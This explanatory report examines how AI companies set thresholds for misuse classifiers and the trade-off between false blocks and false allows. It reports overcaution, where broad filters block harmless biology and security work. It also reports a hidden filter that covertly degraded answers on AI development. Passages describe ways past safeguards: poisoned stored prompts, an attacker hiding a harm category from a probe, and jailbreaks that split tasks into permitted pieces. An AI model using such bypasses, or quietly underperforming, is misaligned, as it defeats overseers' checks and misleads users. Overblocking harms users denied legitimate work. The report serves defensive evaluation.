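Setting a threshold from stored prompts works only if those prompts still resemble real traffic and nobody has tampered with them. When Shire and Kim replaced 1% of the stored prompts with high-scoring harmful ones, the new threshold caught less than 2% of harmful prompts. The threshold was meant to flag 1% of the stored prompts, and the planted ones filled that entire 1%.

A regression test can also miss a loss of detection for a kind of harm that it doesn't cover. In another experiment, Shire and Kim simulated an attacker who controlled the model update and tried to hide one category of harmful prompts from the probe. They succeeded for one of the three categories they targeted, in three out of five attempts, and neither the AUC check nor the check on harmless prompts detected it. A separate set of labelled harmful prompts from all three categories revealed the damage,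 although the simulated attacker hadn't tried to evade that test.

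## How do AI companies set their thresholds?

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have each described a different starting point for setting thresholds, none of which is a target of zero false allows. OpenAI required the first stage of its biology filter to catch a minimum share of biology content. Anthropic's researchers allowed a classifier to flag at most 0.1% of the ordinary conversations in the WildChat collection. Google's team gave each kind of error a weight and looked for the lowest weighted total.

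### OpenAI's biology monitor

OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) describes a two-stage monitor for an agent that browses the web and runs code. A fast classifier first checks whether a text is about biology. If it is, a reasoning model, which works through a problem in writing before it answers, matches the text to a category in a list of biological threats and determines whether the user may see it. The monitor runs on all of the agent's traffic and checks the user's messages, the agent's calls to other software and the final answer.

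OpenAI set the first stage's threshold so that it caught at least 95% of biology-related content in data resembling real traffic. It tested the second stage on deliberately hard cases, including jailbreaks that an earlier version had missed. Biology experts labelled these by hand.

| Stage | What it looks for | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Topic classifier | Any biology | 96.0% | 73.7% |
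| Reasoning model | Dangerous or sensitive help with biology | 83.8% | 64.7% |

About a quarter of what OpenAI's topic classifier passed on wasn't biology, but these errors only use some extra computing power. The first stage's misses matter more, as in Anthropic's cascade. If the classifier misses dangerous biology as often as other biology, about 4% of it gets past the monitor, however good the second stage is.

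OpenAI says that it prioritized recall and that the monitor would sometimes block safe uses. The precision figure doesn't show how often, because precision depends on the mix of test cases. The reasoning model wrongly flagged about 46% of the harmless hard cases if half of the hard cases were dangerous, and about 11% if a fifth were. Neither figure would apply to ordinary conversations, which are much easier to judge.

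OpenAI accepts a 16% miss rate on hard cases in its filter against biological weapons because it expects an attacker to need help many times over weeks or months, during which it can ban accounts. If each harmful request had a 16% chance of getting past the monitor, an attacker who needed ten answers would have to send about 62 requests on average, and each of the 52 or so that the monitor blocked could draw attention to the account. This protection fails if the attacker has a universal jailbreak, so OpenAI made those its main concern. The UK AI Security Institute found seven that worked on early versions of the agent, and OpenAI patched them.

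A few months earlier, OpenAI's *o3 and o4-mini System Card* (2025) had reported a higher figure. Testers spent about 1,000 hours trying to get dangerous biological help and flagged 309 conversations as unsafe. OpenAI then ran a reasoning monitor on these conversations, and the monitor would have blocked 305 of them, or 98.7%. With four misses in 309, the true miss rate on similar conversations could be as high as about 3%.

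The test used conversations that had already finished, so nobody could try a new approach after a block. OpenAI acknowledged this weakness and relied on human monitoring to deal with attackers who adapt. OpenAI also gave no false-block rate alongside the 98.7%. It filled the later test with cases that were hard for the monitor, so the lower figure of 83.8% doesn't mean that the monitor got worse.

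### Small filters and a slower judge

OpenAI uses the same arrangement in other areas. According to its *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard*, small, fast classifiers with high recall pick out content relevant to biology and self-harm, and an internal reasoning classifier called Safety Reasoner then checks it against a detailed policy. Other companies can download a version of Safety Reasoner called gpt-oss-safeguard.

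OpenAI's *Technical report: Research Preview of gpt-oss-safeguard* explains that the reasoning model takes too much time and computing power to run on everything. OpenAI also found that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of well-labelled examples can be more accurate than the reasoning model on complex risks.

A reasoning classifier's main advantage is that its makers can change the policy without retraining it. Help Net Security's *OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard enables developers to build safer AI* reports that OpenAI often launches new models with stricter policies and more computing power for checks, then adjusts the policies as it learns from real use. A false-block rate measured in the first weeks after a launch may therefore be higher than the rate users face later.

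### The filters around GPT-6 Astra

GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, was the first model that OpenAI placed at its "Critical" level for cybersecurity, meaning that with the right tools it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without step-by-step guidance. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes several filters around the model.

In higher-risk uses, one classifier reads the model's activations while the model writes. If they suggest that harmful content is coming, the system pauses the answer until a second check is complete. A false alarm at this stage only delays the answer briefly.

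The two-stage monitor also covers every conversation, for both biology and cybersecurity. It now has two kinds of topic classifier, and a flag from either one sends the text to the reasoning model. The monitor deliberately blocks some legitimate work. For example, users without special access can't get help with chaining exploits or troubleshooting an experiment on a respiratory virus.

Another monitor checks for signs that the model is acting outside the user's instructions. OpenAI describes its thresholds as conservative. When the monitor stops a task in ChatGPT or in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, the user can sometimes review what happened and let the task continue. API tasks stop without that option, so a false alarm does more damage there.

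OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), published two days before the release, warned users that these checks could slow, pause or stop legitimate work, including defensive security work, long agent tasks and work with no obvious connection to cybersecurity. OpenAI expected more friction at launch than it ultimately wanted, but it didn't estimate how many users or tasks would be affected.

The published biology results give some idea of the trade-off. They compare Astra with GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier model.

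| Measure | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Severe requests handled safely (OpenAI's test) | 94.3% | 99.8% |
| Harmless requests refused (OpenAI's test) | 1.1% | 2.2% |
| Dangerous requests refused (SecureBio's test) | 66.2% | 82.9% |
| Harmless requests refused (SecureBio's test) | 1% | 4.7% |

OpenAI tested Astra without its monitors, while SecureBio tested a version with safeguards. In both tests, Astra was safer but refused more harmless requests. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), however, reports that Astra improved on both harmful and harmless requests across the company's general safety tests.

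The model with two bell curves helps distinguish a stricter threshold from a better classifier. SecureBio's results correspond to curves about 2.7 standard deviations apart for Sol and 2.6 for Astra, so the change looks like mostly a stricter threshold. On OpenAI's own test, the distance grew from about 3.9 to 4.9, which suggests the classifier got better at telling severe requests from harmless ones. The two tests may differ because OpenAI's is closer to the data it trained Astra on.

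### Who decides, and by what standard?

OpenAI describes its safeguards and the evidence that they work in an internal Safeguards Report. A Safety Advisory Group reviews the report and makes a recommendation, and the company's leadership decides whether the safeguards are good enough for release. OpenAI publishes a summary without the details that could help attackers.

Under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, safeguards should "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy calls for safeguards in proportion to the risks the company identifies (Anthropic's Transparency Hub, 2025). A later version, quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), recommends that no user or team of users should gain a significantly greater ability to cause a catastrophe. Neither framework sets a numerical limit on false allows or false blocks, so the people who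 apply words such as "sufficiently" and "significantly" have to choose the limits.

The most measurable requirement that Mowshowitz reports is Anthropic's plan for its own staff to become better at finding jailbreaks than all the participants in its bug bounty programs combined. A company could meet that goal with almost any error rate, although better testers would make a test that finds no jailbreaks more convincing.

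In its August 2026 Risk Report, as Mowshowitz describes it, Anthropic estimates the risk of a catastrophe from new kinds of biological weapons at about 2% per decade at the high end. Mowshowitz considers this too low. Even with a correct figure, the company couldn't set a threshold without also knowing how much each false allow adds to the risk, which depends on who receives the answer and what else they need.

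Companies have good reasons not to write a number into a framework. A company can't verify a very low miss rate with a test of realistic size, and a fixed number gives its staff a reason to fit the classifier to the test. But without a number, outsiders can't tell whether a company has relaxed its standard. Mowshowitz expects leading developers to change their written risk thresholds when a model crosses one but seems harmless. A company could relax a vague classifier standard without changing the text.

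The European Union's Digital Services Act requires online services to report indicators of the accuracy and possible error rate of their automated content moderation. However, Anthropic's report under the Act lists prompt classifiers among protections that apply to parts of Claude.ai outside the law's scope. Error rates for the filters that matter most for catastrophic misuse may therefore stay unpublished.

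### Thresholds that customers choose

Some providers let customers set the thresholds for less severe harms. As of 2025, developers using Google's Gemini API could set separate thresholds for categories such as harassment, hate speech and dangerous content. They could block anything with at least a low, medium or high probability of being unsafe, or switch the filter off. Google kept control of some protections, including those for child safety. Microsoft's Azure content filters offered a similar choice, but graded content by severity instead of probability.

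The cost rule needs both probability and severity. A company should treat a 10% chance of a mild insult very differently from a 10% chance of a credible threat, but a filter based on probability alone would treat them the same. A filter based on severity alone doesn't show how likely the classifier is to be wrong.

With gpt-oss-safeguard, customers write the policy themselves. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-safeguard-120b* explains that they can also choose low, medium or high reasoning effort, and can read the model's reasoning for each decision. A customer who finds the filter too strict would rewrite the policy instead of changing a score threshold. A written policy is easier to understand than a score, but it is harder to predict how an edit will affect the error rates, so the customer needs to retest after each change.

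It makes sense to let customers set the threshold when both kinds of error would mostly harm them. The makers of a crime-writing tool and a homework app know better than Google how much violence their users should see. A biological attack would harm people who never agreed to the threshold, so AI companies have a strong reason to set the threshold for biological weapons content themselves.

### Trusted access

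Trusted access means looser filters for users whose identity and purpose the company has checked. It lets a company use several filter thresholds for one model. The cost rule supports a higher threshold for a group of users whose requests are less often harmful, because a suspicious request from that group is more likely to be innocent.

The table uses the earlier example, in which the means are 3 apart and a false allow is as bad as a million false blocks. The shares of harmful requests are invented.

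| Group | Harmful requests | Harmless requests blocked | Harmful requests allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accounts flagged as risky | 1 in 1,000 | 79% | 0.007% |
| Ordinary users | 1 in 100,000 | 23% | 1.2% |
| Vetted users | 1 in 10 million | 1.2% | 23% |

The vetted group's filter allows 23% of harmful requests, but harmful requests are so rare in that group that about 1 request in 43 million is a false allow, compared with about 1 in 8.6 million among ordinary users. A false block is probably also worse for a vetted professional than for someone who is merely curious, which would justify an even higher threshold.

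OpenAI runs something close to these three settings. For accounts OpenAI considers risky, Astra refuses most of the dual-use security work it normally helps with. Vetted security researchers and defenders can apply for a setting called Daybreak Blue. OpenAI measured how many tasks Astra completed with and without that setting.

| Task | Standard access | Daybreak Blue |
|---|---|---|
| Building an exploit to prove that a flaw is real | 2.4% | 92% |
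| Simulated attacks to test defenses | 7.4% | 76.9% |

When the user is a security professional, most of the standard setting's blocks on these tasks are false blocks. Even with Daybreak Blue, Astra fully completed only 3.5% of requests in a separate test of advanced cybersecurity work, much of which falls outside the program's purpose.

A separate program gives life-science organizations more help with sensitive biology. In both programs, OpenAI still monitors users and blocks the most dangerous categories of help.

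Anthropic also lets certain outside organizations test unreleased models with weaker cybersecurity safeguards. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* reports that the company asked all of them to commit to a set of safety practices. The request came after models under test reached real systems through such organizations' test environments.

Trusted access makes identity checks part of the safety system. If an attacker takes over a vetted account, the looser threshold applies to the attacker. OpenAI lists account takeover as a threat and requires individual members to turn on stronger account security. A company that reports only the error rate of its standard filter leaves out vetted users, the group with the highest false-allow rate.

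### The traffic no classifier checked

Anthropic disclosed in August 2026 that its bioweapons classifiers had not run for eleven months on any traffic from its human feedback platforms, where contractors talk to models and rate their answers. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, reports that about 50,000 people had access and produced around 133 million exchanges between May 2025 and April 2026.

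The cause was a setting meant only for internal use. It switched off both blocking and the logging that would have alerted someone to suspicious exchanges. Outside vendors had vetted the contractors, and many of these vendors had no screening that could stop even the less capable kind of attacker Anthropic worries about. Anthropic thinks such an attacker could probably have got a job at one of them.

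Anthropic later had Claude Sonnet 5 read every message people sent during the period. Of the 1,197 transcripts it flagged as high risk, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams, 378 came from deliberate attempts to test the model, and 62 were neither. According to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026), the company found no evidence of misuse and has closed the gap. That is reassuring, but Sonnet 5 was itself acting as a classifier, and its miss rate is unknown.

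*Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary on the disclosure, notes that the company revised its assessment of the risk from known chemical and biological weapons but still rated it no higher than "low". Mowshowitz agrees with Anthropic that the main worry is other gaps of the same kind. The same Risk Report describes a second gap, in which a few contractors obtained a key that gave them unrestricted conversations with Claude Mythos Preview.

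The classifiers' published error rates, even if correct, may not describe this traffic. If a classifier misses 1% of the harmful requests it reads, and 2% of all harmful requests arrive by a route it doesn't cover, the overall miss rate is about 3%. Even a perfect classifier could only reduce it to 2%. The uncovered share could also grow quickly, because attackers who learn of an open route will choose it.

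Gaps in coverage can also be deliberate. OpenAI doesn't run Astra's monitor for unauthorized actions on one of its older interfaces, where the model can't reason and use tools at the same time. On another interface, the monitor can read some requests but can't link them into a single task or pause that task automatically. Outsiders interpreting an error rate therefore also need to know what share of traffic the classifier reads and what it can do about a flag. Anthropic is now building controls to stop its own employees from accidentally running agents with weaker protections.

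### What the companies publish

Companies publish more counts of what they caught than estimates of their errors. For example, Anthropic sent 2,018 reports of newly identified child sexual abuse material in the first half of 2026 after a classifier detected it, but that number doesn't measure how much the classifier missed.

Appeals provide a partial check on false blocks. Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* (2026) reports that in the second half of 2025 the company banned 1.45 million accounts, received about 52,000 appeals and reversed about 1,700 bans. The reversals amount to 3.3% of appealed bans, or 0.12% of all bans. The true share of mistaken bans could be much higher, because more than 96% of banned accounts didn't appeal. People are even less likely to complain about a single wrongful refusal.

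The table covers the documents discussed so far.

| Company | What it publishes | What those documents leave out |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | The minimum recall for its first biology filter; recall and precision for both stages in 2025; Astra's results on harmful and harmless biology requests | How often its monitors stop harmless work in ordinary use; how many cases the 2025 agent tests contained; the full Safeguards Report |
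| Anthropic | The 0.1% flag limit used in its research; refusal rates in production; counts of attempted and successful attacks; bans and appeals | What share of production refusals were mistakes; how many requests the outside cybersecurity test of Fable 5 contained |
| Google | The weights it gave to each error when it designed its cyberattack probes; the probes' error rates in tests | How often the deployed probes flag real traffic, and how many of those flags are mistakes |

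## What happened when Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 with broad filters?

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on June 9, 2026, with filters that it knew would stop many harmless requests. It then revised them three times in three months, twice to reduce false blocks and once to stop a false allow.

### The launch in June

Fable 5 is the same model as the restricted Claude Mythos 5, with more safeguards. Its new classifiers covered cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and distillation (collecting a model's answers to train a competing one). In Anthropic's apps, flagged requests went to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, and the user saw a notice. Developers using the API got a refusal unless they had turned on this fallback.

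Anthropic reported that the filters triggered in under 5% of sessions. That figure includes both correct and mistaken flags, and the flags were concentrated in a few subjects. According to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article in the newsletter The Batch, the testing company Vals AI found that Fable 5 refused nearly 100% of biology and cybersecurity questions.

Anthropic made the biology filter broad on purpose. It had previously blocked only a narrow set of questions about biological weapons, but it now worried that well-resourced attackers would seek help with research. Mythos 5 was better than specialized models at predicting how genetic changes would affect the shell of a virus used in gene therapy, and the same skill could help someone design a dangerous virus. Legitimate work can also look like misuse, since scientists who make live vaccines have to grow the pathogen they want to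 protect against.

Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) explains that the company launched the model with almost all biology requests blocked. The alternative it describes was to delay the launch for "weeks or months" while Anthropic refined the filter. Launching with the broad filter was better for users who rarely ask about biology, because they got a better model sooner. Even biologists lost little compared with a delay, since they could still use Opus 4.8. Anthropic could also have launched on time with a narrower filter, but it judged that misuse might be catastrophic.

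### What users complained about

Rob T. Lee of the SANS Institute, which trains security professionals, told CSO that Fable 5 had sent routine incident response and basic forensic work to Opus 4.8. Anthropic's July list of harmless security work includes incident response, so at least some of these handoffs were false blocks by the company's definition.

Exploring ChatGPT's *Anthropic Released Fable 5* describes a fallback after a request to summarize Anthropic's launch article. The Executive Brief's *Claude Fable 5 blocks “Hello” in under 5% of sessions, Anthropic admits* lists a user's request that Anthropic let Fable 5 work on non-research lab management systems. That title is misleading because the 5% covers all fallbacks, not just those triggered by "Hello". Noqta reports that a researcher's one-word message, "Hello", did trigger the filters, as did an immunologist's use of the word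 "cancer".

In the "Hello" case, the researcher's saved memories may have triggered the block if they mentioned biology. According to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5*, the classifiers check everything the model reads, including saved memories, files and search results. Rewording the greeting wouldn't help if the memories were the cause.

A false block can also affect later answers, because after a fallback the conversation stays with the Opus model until the user switches back. The original message may then trigger the filter again.

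These examples show what kinds of mistakes the filters made, but not how often they made them. Anthropic acknowledged the general complaint in its June statement, saying that many users found the safeguards "overly broad". Andrej Karpathy, an AI researcher who had recently joined the company, called them "a little too trigger-happy for launch", as Goldman (2026) reports in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*.

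### The hidden filter

Another filter screened for requests about developing leading AI models, such as building the infrastructure to train them. Anthropic was concerned about speeding up other developers who might lack comparable safeguards. Fable 5 still answered these requests, but Anthropic deliberately made the answers less useful without telling the user. Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables* quotes the original system card, which lists methods such as changing the prompt, steering the model's activations and slightly retraining the model.

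Anthropic estimated that this hidden filter would affect about 0.03% of traffic, from fewer than 0.1% of organizations. Noqta instead gives 0.05% of tasks, which is probably an error. Neither figure includes the visible filters, which triggered in up to 5% of sessions. Both are also unrelated to the 0.05% of production traffic that Anthropic's earlier weapons classifiers refused. mkotlikov points out in *Fable 5 Considered Harmful* that the 0.03% measures how often the hidden filter acted, not how often it was wrong.

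The reaction was hostile, even from some people who accepted the visible filters. Interconnects said Anthropic was entitled to restrict biology and cybersecurity openly, but objected to the company making the model less capable without telling users. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, called the policy "secret sabotage".

Anthropic apologized and reversed the policy within two days. Flagged requests about AI development would now visibly fall back to Opus 4.8. *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude* (Willison, 2026) quotes the company's explanation that users can probe a visible filter, so making it robust enough takes time, whereas a hidden filter can be narrower and produce very few false positives. A spokesperson warned that users might see more false positives while the company refined the new version.

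The reasoning is sound, because an attacker who sees a block knows to try again. Suppose the weaker classifier from the earlier examples, with means 3 apart, must limit an attacker's chance of success to 5%. If the attacker tries only once, the classifier has to block 8.8% of harmless requests. If the attacker sees each block and tries 20 independent rewordings, the classifier can miss only about 0.26% of attempts, so it has to block 42% of harmless requests.

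However, users who get a poor answer can't tell whether a hidden filter caused it, so they are unlikely to report false positives. Outsiders therefore had no way to check Anthropic's claim that there were very few, and Anthropic would have received fewer useful complaints.

### The July redeployment

On June 12, the US government imposed export controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after learning that Amazon researchers had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. The researchers got the model to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit the flaw. Anthropic couldn't verify users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone. Fable 5 returned on July 1.

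Anthropic found that less capable models, including Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, could identify the same flaws. Every model it tested, even the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same demonstration. If these findings are right, the bypass gave attackers little they couldn't get elsewhere. Anthropic had an interest in playing down the problem, but it named the models it had tested.

Anthropic nevertheless trained a new classifier, which blocked the reported technique in over 99% of cases. The company acknowledged that the classifier would also flag more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging, but didn't say how many more. AInauten's *Fable 5 Returns with Stricter Safeguards and Opus Fallbacks* cites a report that Fable 5's scores on one set of benchmarks fell about 10 points from June. The figure is third-hand and doesn't establish that the filter caused the drop.

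Because Anthropic had trained the classifier to stop this technique, the 99% figure is weak evidence of how well it would stop new ones. The company accepted more false blocks to stop what it considered routine defensive work. The harm from that one bypass hardly explains this choice, which is easier to understand when the government has restricted the whole product.

Anthropic later proposed a scale for rating how serious a jailbreak is. A jailbreak that gives attackers nothing beyond their existing tools normally gets the lowest rating, zero. On Anthropic's account, the Amazon bypass would probably have received that rating.

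### The safety margin

Anthropic deliberately blocks some requests that look harmless, which it calls a "safety margin", so only requests that look very clearly safe get through. It made this margin much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model. In July, Anthropic said it still blocked "a large fraction" of low-risk security work, such as scanning publicly accessible systems, although it would prefer to allow some of the requests in the margin.

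A larger margin lowers the threshold, which also helps against weak jailbreaks. If a jailbreak makes requests look only slightly safer, most of the additional requests it gets through will come from the margin and be fairly harmless.

For example, suppose a disguise lowers every harmful request's score by 1. The table shows how the weaker classifier would perform with and without a wide margin.

| Threshold | Harmless requests blocked | Harmful requests allowed | Harmful requests allowed when disguised |
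|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 (narrow margin) | 6.7% | 6.7% | 31% |
| 0.5 (wide margin) | 31% | 0.6% | 6.7% |

The wide margin makes the disguise much less useful, but it blocks more than four times as many harmless requests. It also offers little protection against a jailbreak that makes the most harmful requests look completely ordinary.

### The August rewrite

On August 7, Anthropic announced a new biology classifier that reduced biology-related fallbacks by about 85% in the company's tests. Anthropic had rewritten the classifier's constitution to describe permitted uses in more detail, consulted internal and outside experts, and retrained the classifier on new data. Users could then get Fable 5's help with everyday health questions, lab results and biology lessons, and clinicians could get more help than before.

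Requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design still triggered a fallback, so Anthropic said Fable 5 wasn't yet usable for professional biology research or drug development. These requests now went to the newer Opus 5, which probably made each fallback less disruptive for researchers.

The rewrite came about two months after launch, which is consistent with Anthropic's estimate of how long a delay would have lasted. The timing suggests that many of the original false blocks resulted from launching early.

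Anthropic didn't publish a false-allow rate for either version. It said only that it had verified the new classifier would "generally trigger" on harmful and dual-use research. Without those rates, outsiders can't tell how much the classifier improved.

Suppose the old filter was the weaker classifier with a threshold of 0.5, which blocks 31% of harmless requests and misses 0.6% of harmful ones. To cut false blocks by 85%, its makers could raise the threshold to about 1.7, but the filter would miss about 9% of harmful requests. They could also keep misses at 0.6% by building a classifier that separates the means by about 4.2 instead of 3. Users would see the same drop in fallbacks either way.

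The 85% also reflects a policy change. In June, Anthropic meant to block questions about lab results, so the classifier was working as designed when it flagged them. In August, the company decided to allow these questions. That change alone would have reduced fallbacks, although Anthropic says the classifier also got better at telling harmless requests from dual-use ones.

### Fable 5.1 and the November pause

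Anthropic released Fable 5.1 on September 1 with the same biology safeguards and revised cybersecurity filters. ITPro's *Anthropic says Claude Fable 5.1 ‘sets a new standard’* reports the company's figure of a 60% reduction in false positives. According to the Fable 5.1 system card, the filters produced fewer false positives than Fable 5's did at launch, even though Anthropic had widened the safety margin because the new model was more capable.

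False blocks fell despite the wider margin partly because Anthropic began allowing users to look for flaws in source code, which defenders usually have. It still blocked searches for flaws in compiled programs, which it considers more typical of attackers. The filters also flagged less of the work Anthropic had always meant to allow, such as fixing known flaws.

Unlike the August announcement, the card includes evidence about false allows:

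- The classifiers "fully saturate" an internal test of harmful cybersecurity examples, which means that they caught essentially all of them. The card doesn't give the number of examples.
- In another internal test, an automated attacker could make 400 calls to the model, see when a filter blocked it and go back to try something else. Fable 5.1 resisted about as well as Fable 5.
- The security company Gray Swan used an automated attacker to seek answers to 100 harmful and 100 dual-use questions. It got useful answers to none of the harmful ones and two of the dual-use ones.

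By the rule of three, the Gray Swan result is consistent with a success rate of up to about 3% on similar harmful questions. Together, these tests are reasonable evidence that Anthropic reduced false blocks without making the cybersecurity filters much easier to bypass.

Another test shows that a false allow can be hard to define. Testers at Trajectory Labs spent about 74 hours trying to get Fable 5.1 to reproduce known exploits. In ten sessions, they split the task into requests that Anthropic's policy permits, such as writing a fix and a test for it. Four of these sessions led to a working exploit, but only with help from a less capable model. Anthropic doesn't count the individual answers as filter failures, and expects that weaker models could have produced similar material. Counting errors separately for each request would therefore give no false allows, although the testers ended up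 with four exploits.

The remaining false blocks can also cost users money. As of September, Anthropic charged for requests that its biology, distillation and AI-development filters blocked before the model had written anything. It did this to discourage coordinated attacks, and didn't charge for such blocks in other categories. The company said its false-positive rates were lowest in the three categories it charged for, but didn't give the rates.

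On November 30, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company had paused general release of new frontier models until its misuse filters improved. In June, Anthropic had used broad filters to avoid a delay. Better filters could produce fewer false allows, fewer false blocks or both, so the pause alone doesn't show that Anthropic had come to see false blocks as more serious.

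### How fallback distorted benchmarks

The filters also made it hard for outsiders to measure what Fable 5 could do. When a test question triggered a filter, evaluators could accept Opus 4.8's answer or count the refusal as a failure. Vals AI published results for both methods.

| Test | Opus 4.8's answers included | Refusals counted as failures |
|---|---|---|
| Vals Index (overall score) | 75.14% | 74.92% |
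| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 93.18% | 55.56% |

The choice hardly changed the overall score, but it moved Fable 5 from second place to 94th on GPQA Diamond, a public science test. The gap of about 38 points comes from questions that Fable 5's filters stopped and Opus 4.8 then answered correctly, so the filters must have stopped at least 38% of the test's questions.

Artificial Analysis included the fallback answers in its ranking, so Fable 5 came first with a score of 64.9 even though Opus 4.8 had handled about 8% of the tasks. On Agents' Last Exam, a test of long tasks, evaluators reported that the filters intervened in about 35% of tasks. The pass rate was 22.8% on tasks Fable 5 handled alone and 17.6% on tasks where Opus 4.8 took over. Claude Code showed the switch to Opus 4.8 only in a separate log, so evaluators who didn't check it could credit Fable 5 with Opus 4.8's work.

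A score that includes fallbacks is useful to customers because it measures the product they would get. It is less useful for judging how capable, and therefore how dangerous, the underlying model is. It also goes out of date when Anthropic changes the filters, even if the model stays the same.

Tests of over-refusal can mislead in the opposite direction. The Fable 5.1 card reports that Fable 5 refuses only 0.01% of harmless requests on sensitive topics when accessed through the API. Anthropic ran this test without the extra filters it uses in production, so the result measures the model's own refusals rather than what a biologist would have experienced in June.

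### What outsiders could and couldn't see

For the first three versions of the filters, Anthropic published much better information about one kind of error than the other.

| Version | Evidence on false blocks | Evidence on false allows |
|---|---|---|
| June launch | Fallbacks in under 5% of sessions | No universal jailbreak in over 1,000 hours of a bug bounty; a partner's test with no harmful answers |
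| July retraining | More flags on routine coding, with no figure | Over 99% of attempts with one known technique blocked |
| August rewrite | About 85% fewer biology fallbacks | A statement that the filter still generally triggers |
| Fable 5.1 | A 60% reduction in false positives | Near-perfect results on an internal test; several attempts to get past the filters |

Anthropic said at launch and again in August that it had chosen false blocks over false allows, so the case is good evidence that a leading company made this choice knowingly. It is weaker evidence that a strict numerical target causes overblocking, because Anthropic didn't publish a numerical limit on false allows for Fable 5 and explained its choice by the severity of the harm and its wish to launch soon.

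We also can't tell from this case whether the choice was right. We would need to know how many harmful requests the broad filters stopped that narrower ones would have allowed, and how much damage those requests could have done.

Outsiders are unlikely to learn this from experience. Someone who is wrongly blocked and sees a notice can complain, while an attacker who gets past the filter has reason to keep quiet. Anthropic can search for misses in the traffic it keeps for 30 days, but it will find only those its monitoring recognizes. Even if there were no known attacks, that would be weak evidence that the broad filters were necessary, because few people attempt a biological attack and most of them would probably fail anyway.

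Public complaints therefore mostly push a company to loosen its filters, and they are a poor guide to how far it can safely loosen them. The pressure can also reverse suddenly. Amazon reported a single bypass that, by Anthropic's account, revealed only what other models could provide, yet the report led to a suspension of nearly three weeks and a stricter filter.

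## How could the target be written to reward better classifiers?

A company has good reasons to keep zero false allows as its target. Some harms are irreversible, and a company that fears a biological attack shouldn't treat a missed weapons request as routine. A target of zero is also hard to relax. A product team with a launch date can ask to raise a 0.1% limit to 0.2%, but any allowance above zero is plainly an exception that somebody has to approve. Staff may also read a stated tolerance as permission and stop looking for the causes of misses once the total is within the limit.

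These arguments support aiming for zero false allows, but zero works badly as a pass mark. It implies that a false allow is infinitely worse than a false block, and a perfect score on a small corpus is weak evidence of a low miss rate. It also doesn't end the bargaining, because a team that can't change the limit can still argue that its one missed case was mislabelled, and outsiders are less likely to notice a changed label than a changed limit.

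Requiring zero misses also means that good classifiers can fail by chance. Suppose testers use 1,000 new harmful requests each quarter. A classifier that misses only 0.1% of harmful requests has a 37% chance of catching all of them in one quarter, and about a 2% chance of doing so four quarters in a row.

A company can keep zero misses as an aim by investigating each one. The investigators would check whether the label was correct, look for similar requests that also get through, and find out whether the classifier, the threshold or a software fault caused the miss. The miss should stay in the published count after the fix, because otherwise the team could reach a perfect score just by patching known misses. A miss that exposes a universal jailbreak could justify stopping a release, but one that depends on a single chance wording probably wouldn't.

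*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar policy for a hypothetical developer. The developer accepts some risk but keeps looking for weaknesses in its safeguards after release. It fixes them, or restricts access to the model, before the estimated risk passes a fixed threshold.

### An upper bound instead of an observed zero

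The most direct replacement for a target of zero misses is a limit on the upper confidence bound, such as requiring 95% confidence that the true miss rate is below 1%. A team needs at least 299 harmful cases to show this, and with more cases it can miss a few and still pass. The table applies this target to the weaker classifier from the earlier examples, with means 3 apart.

| Harmful cases in the test | Misses permitted by the 1% bound | Harmless requests blocked under the bound | Harmless requests blocked under a zero target |
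|---|---|---|---|
| 299 | 0 | 45% | 45% |
| 1,000 | 4 | 35% | 60% |
| 10,000 | 83 | 27% | 80% |

A team that adds harmful cases to its test has to block more harmless requests to meet a zero target. With the bound, the added cases make the estimate more precise and let the team block fewer harmless requests, so it has a reason to collect a larger test. But the bound doesn't prevent overblocking, because a classifier that blocks everything still passes. The bound is valid only if nobody has fitted the classifier to the test cases.

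The confidence level should depend on how bad each kind of wrong decision would be. Jiang and Yang show that if a factory approves every process whose measured quality meets the requirement, a process exactly at the requirement passes about half the time. They add a safety margin that depends on the sample size and on how bad it is to approve a bad process compared with rejecting a good one. By their formula, 95% confidence is right if approving a bad process is 19 times as bad as rejecting a good one. At a ratio of 999 to 1, the right level is 99.9%, which would cut the permitted misses in 1,000 cases from four to one.

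### The Neyman–Pearson umbrella method

Makers might simply choose the loosest threshold that keeps the observed error rate within the limit. Tong, Feng and Li (2016), in *Neyman-Pearson (NP) Classification Algorithms and NP Receiver Operating Characteristics (NP-ROC)*, simulated this on 1,000 data sets with a 5% limit, and only about half of the resulting classifiers had a true error rate below 5%. Their "umbrella algorithm" adds a margin and works with any classifier that produces scores. Applied to false allows, it has four steps:

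1. Split the harmful cases in half at random. Train the classifier on one half, together with the harmless cases.
2. Score the n cases in the other half and sort them from lowest to highest.
3. For each rank r, calculate the chance that a threshold at the r-th lowest score has a true miss rate above the limit α. This chance is at most Σ C(n, j) α^j (1 − α)^(n − j), summed from j = 0 to r − 1, where C(n, j) is the number of ways to choose j cases out of n.
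4. Take the highest rank at which this chance is no more than the tolerated risk δ, and block every request that scores at or above that threshold.

The method assumes that the n cases were not used in training and are independent draws from the same source as future harmful requests.

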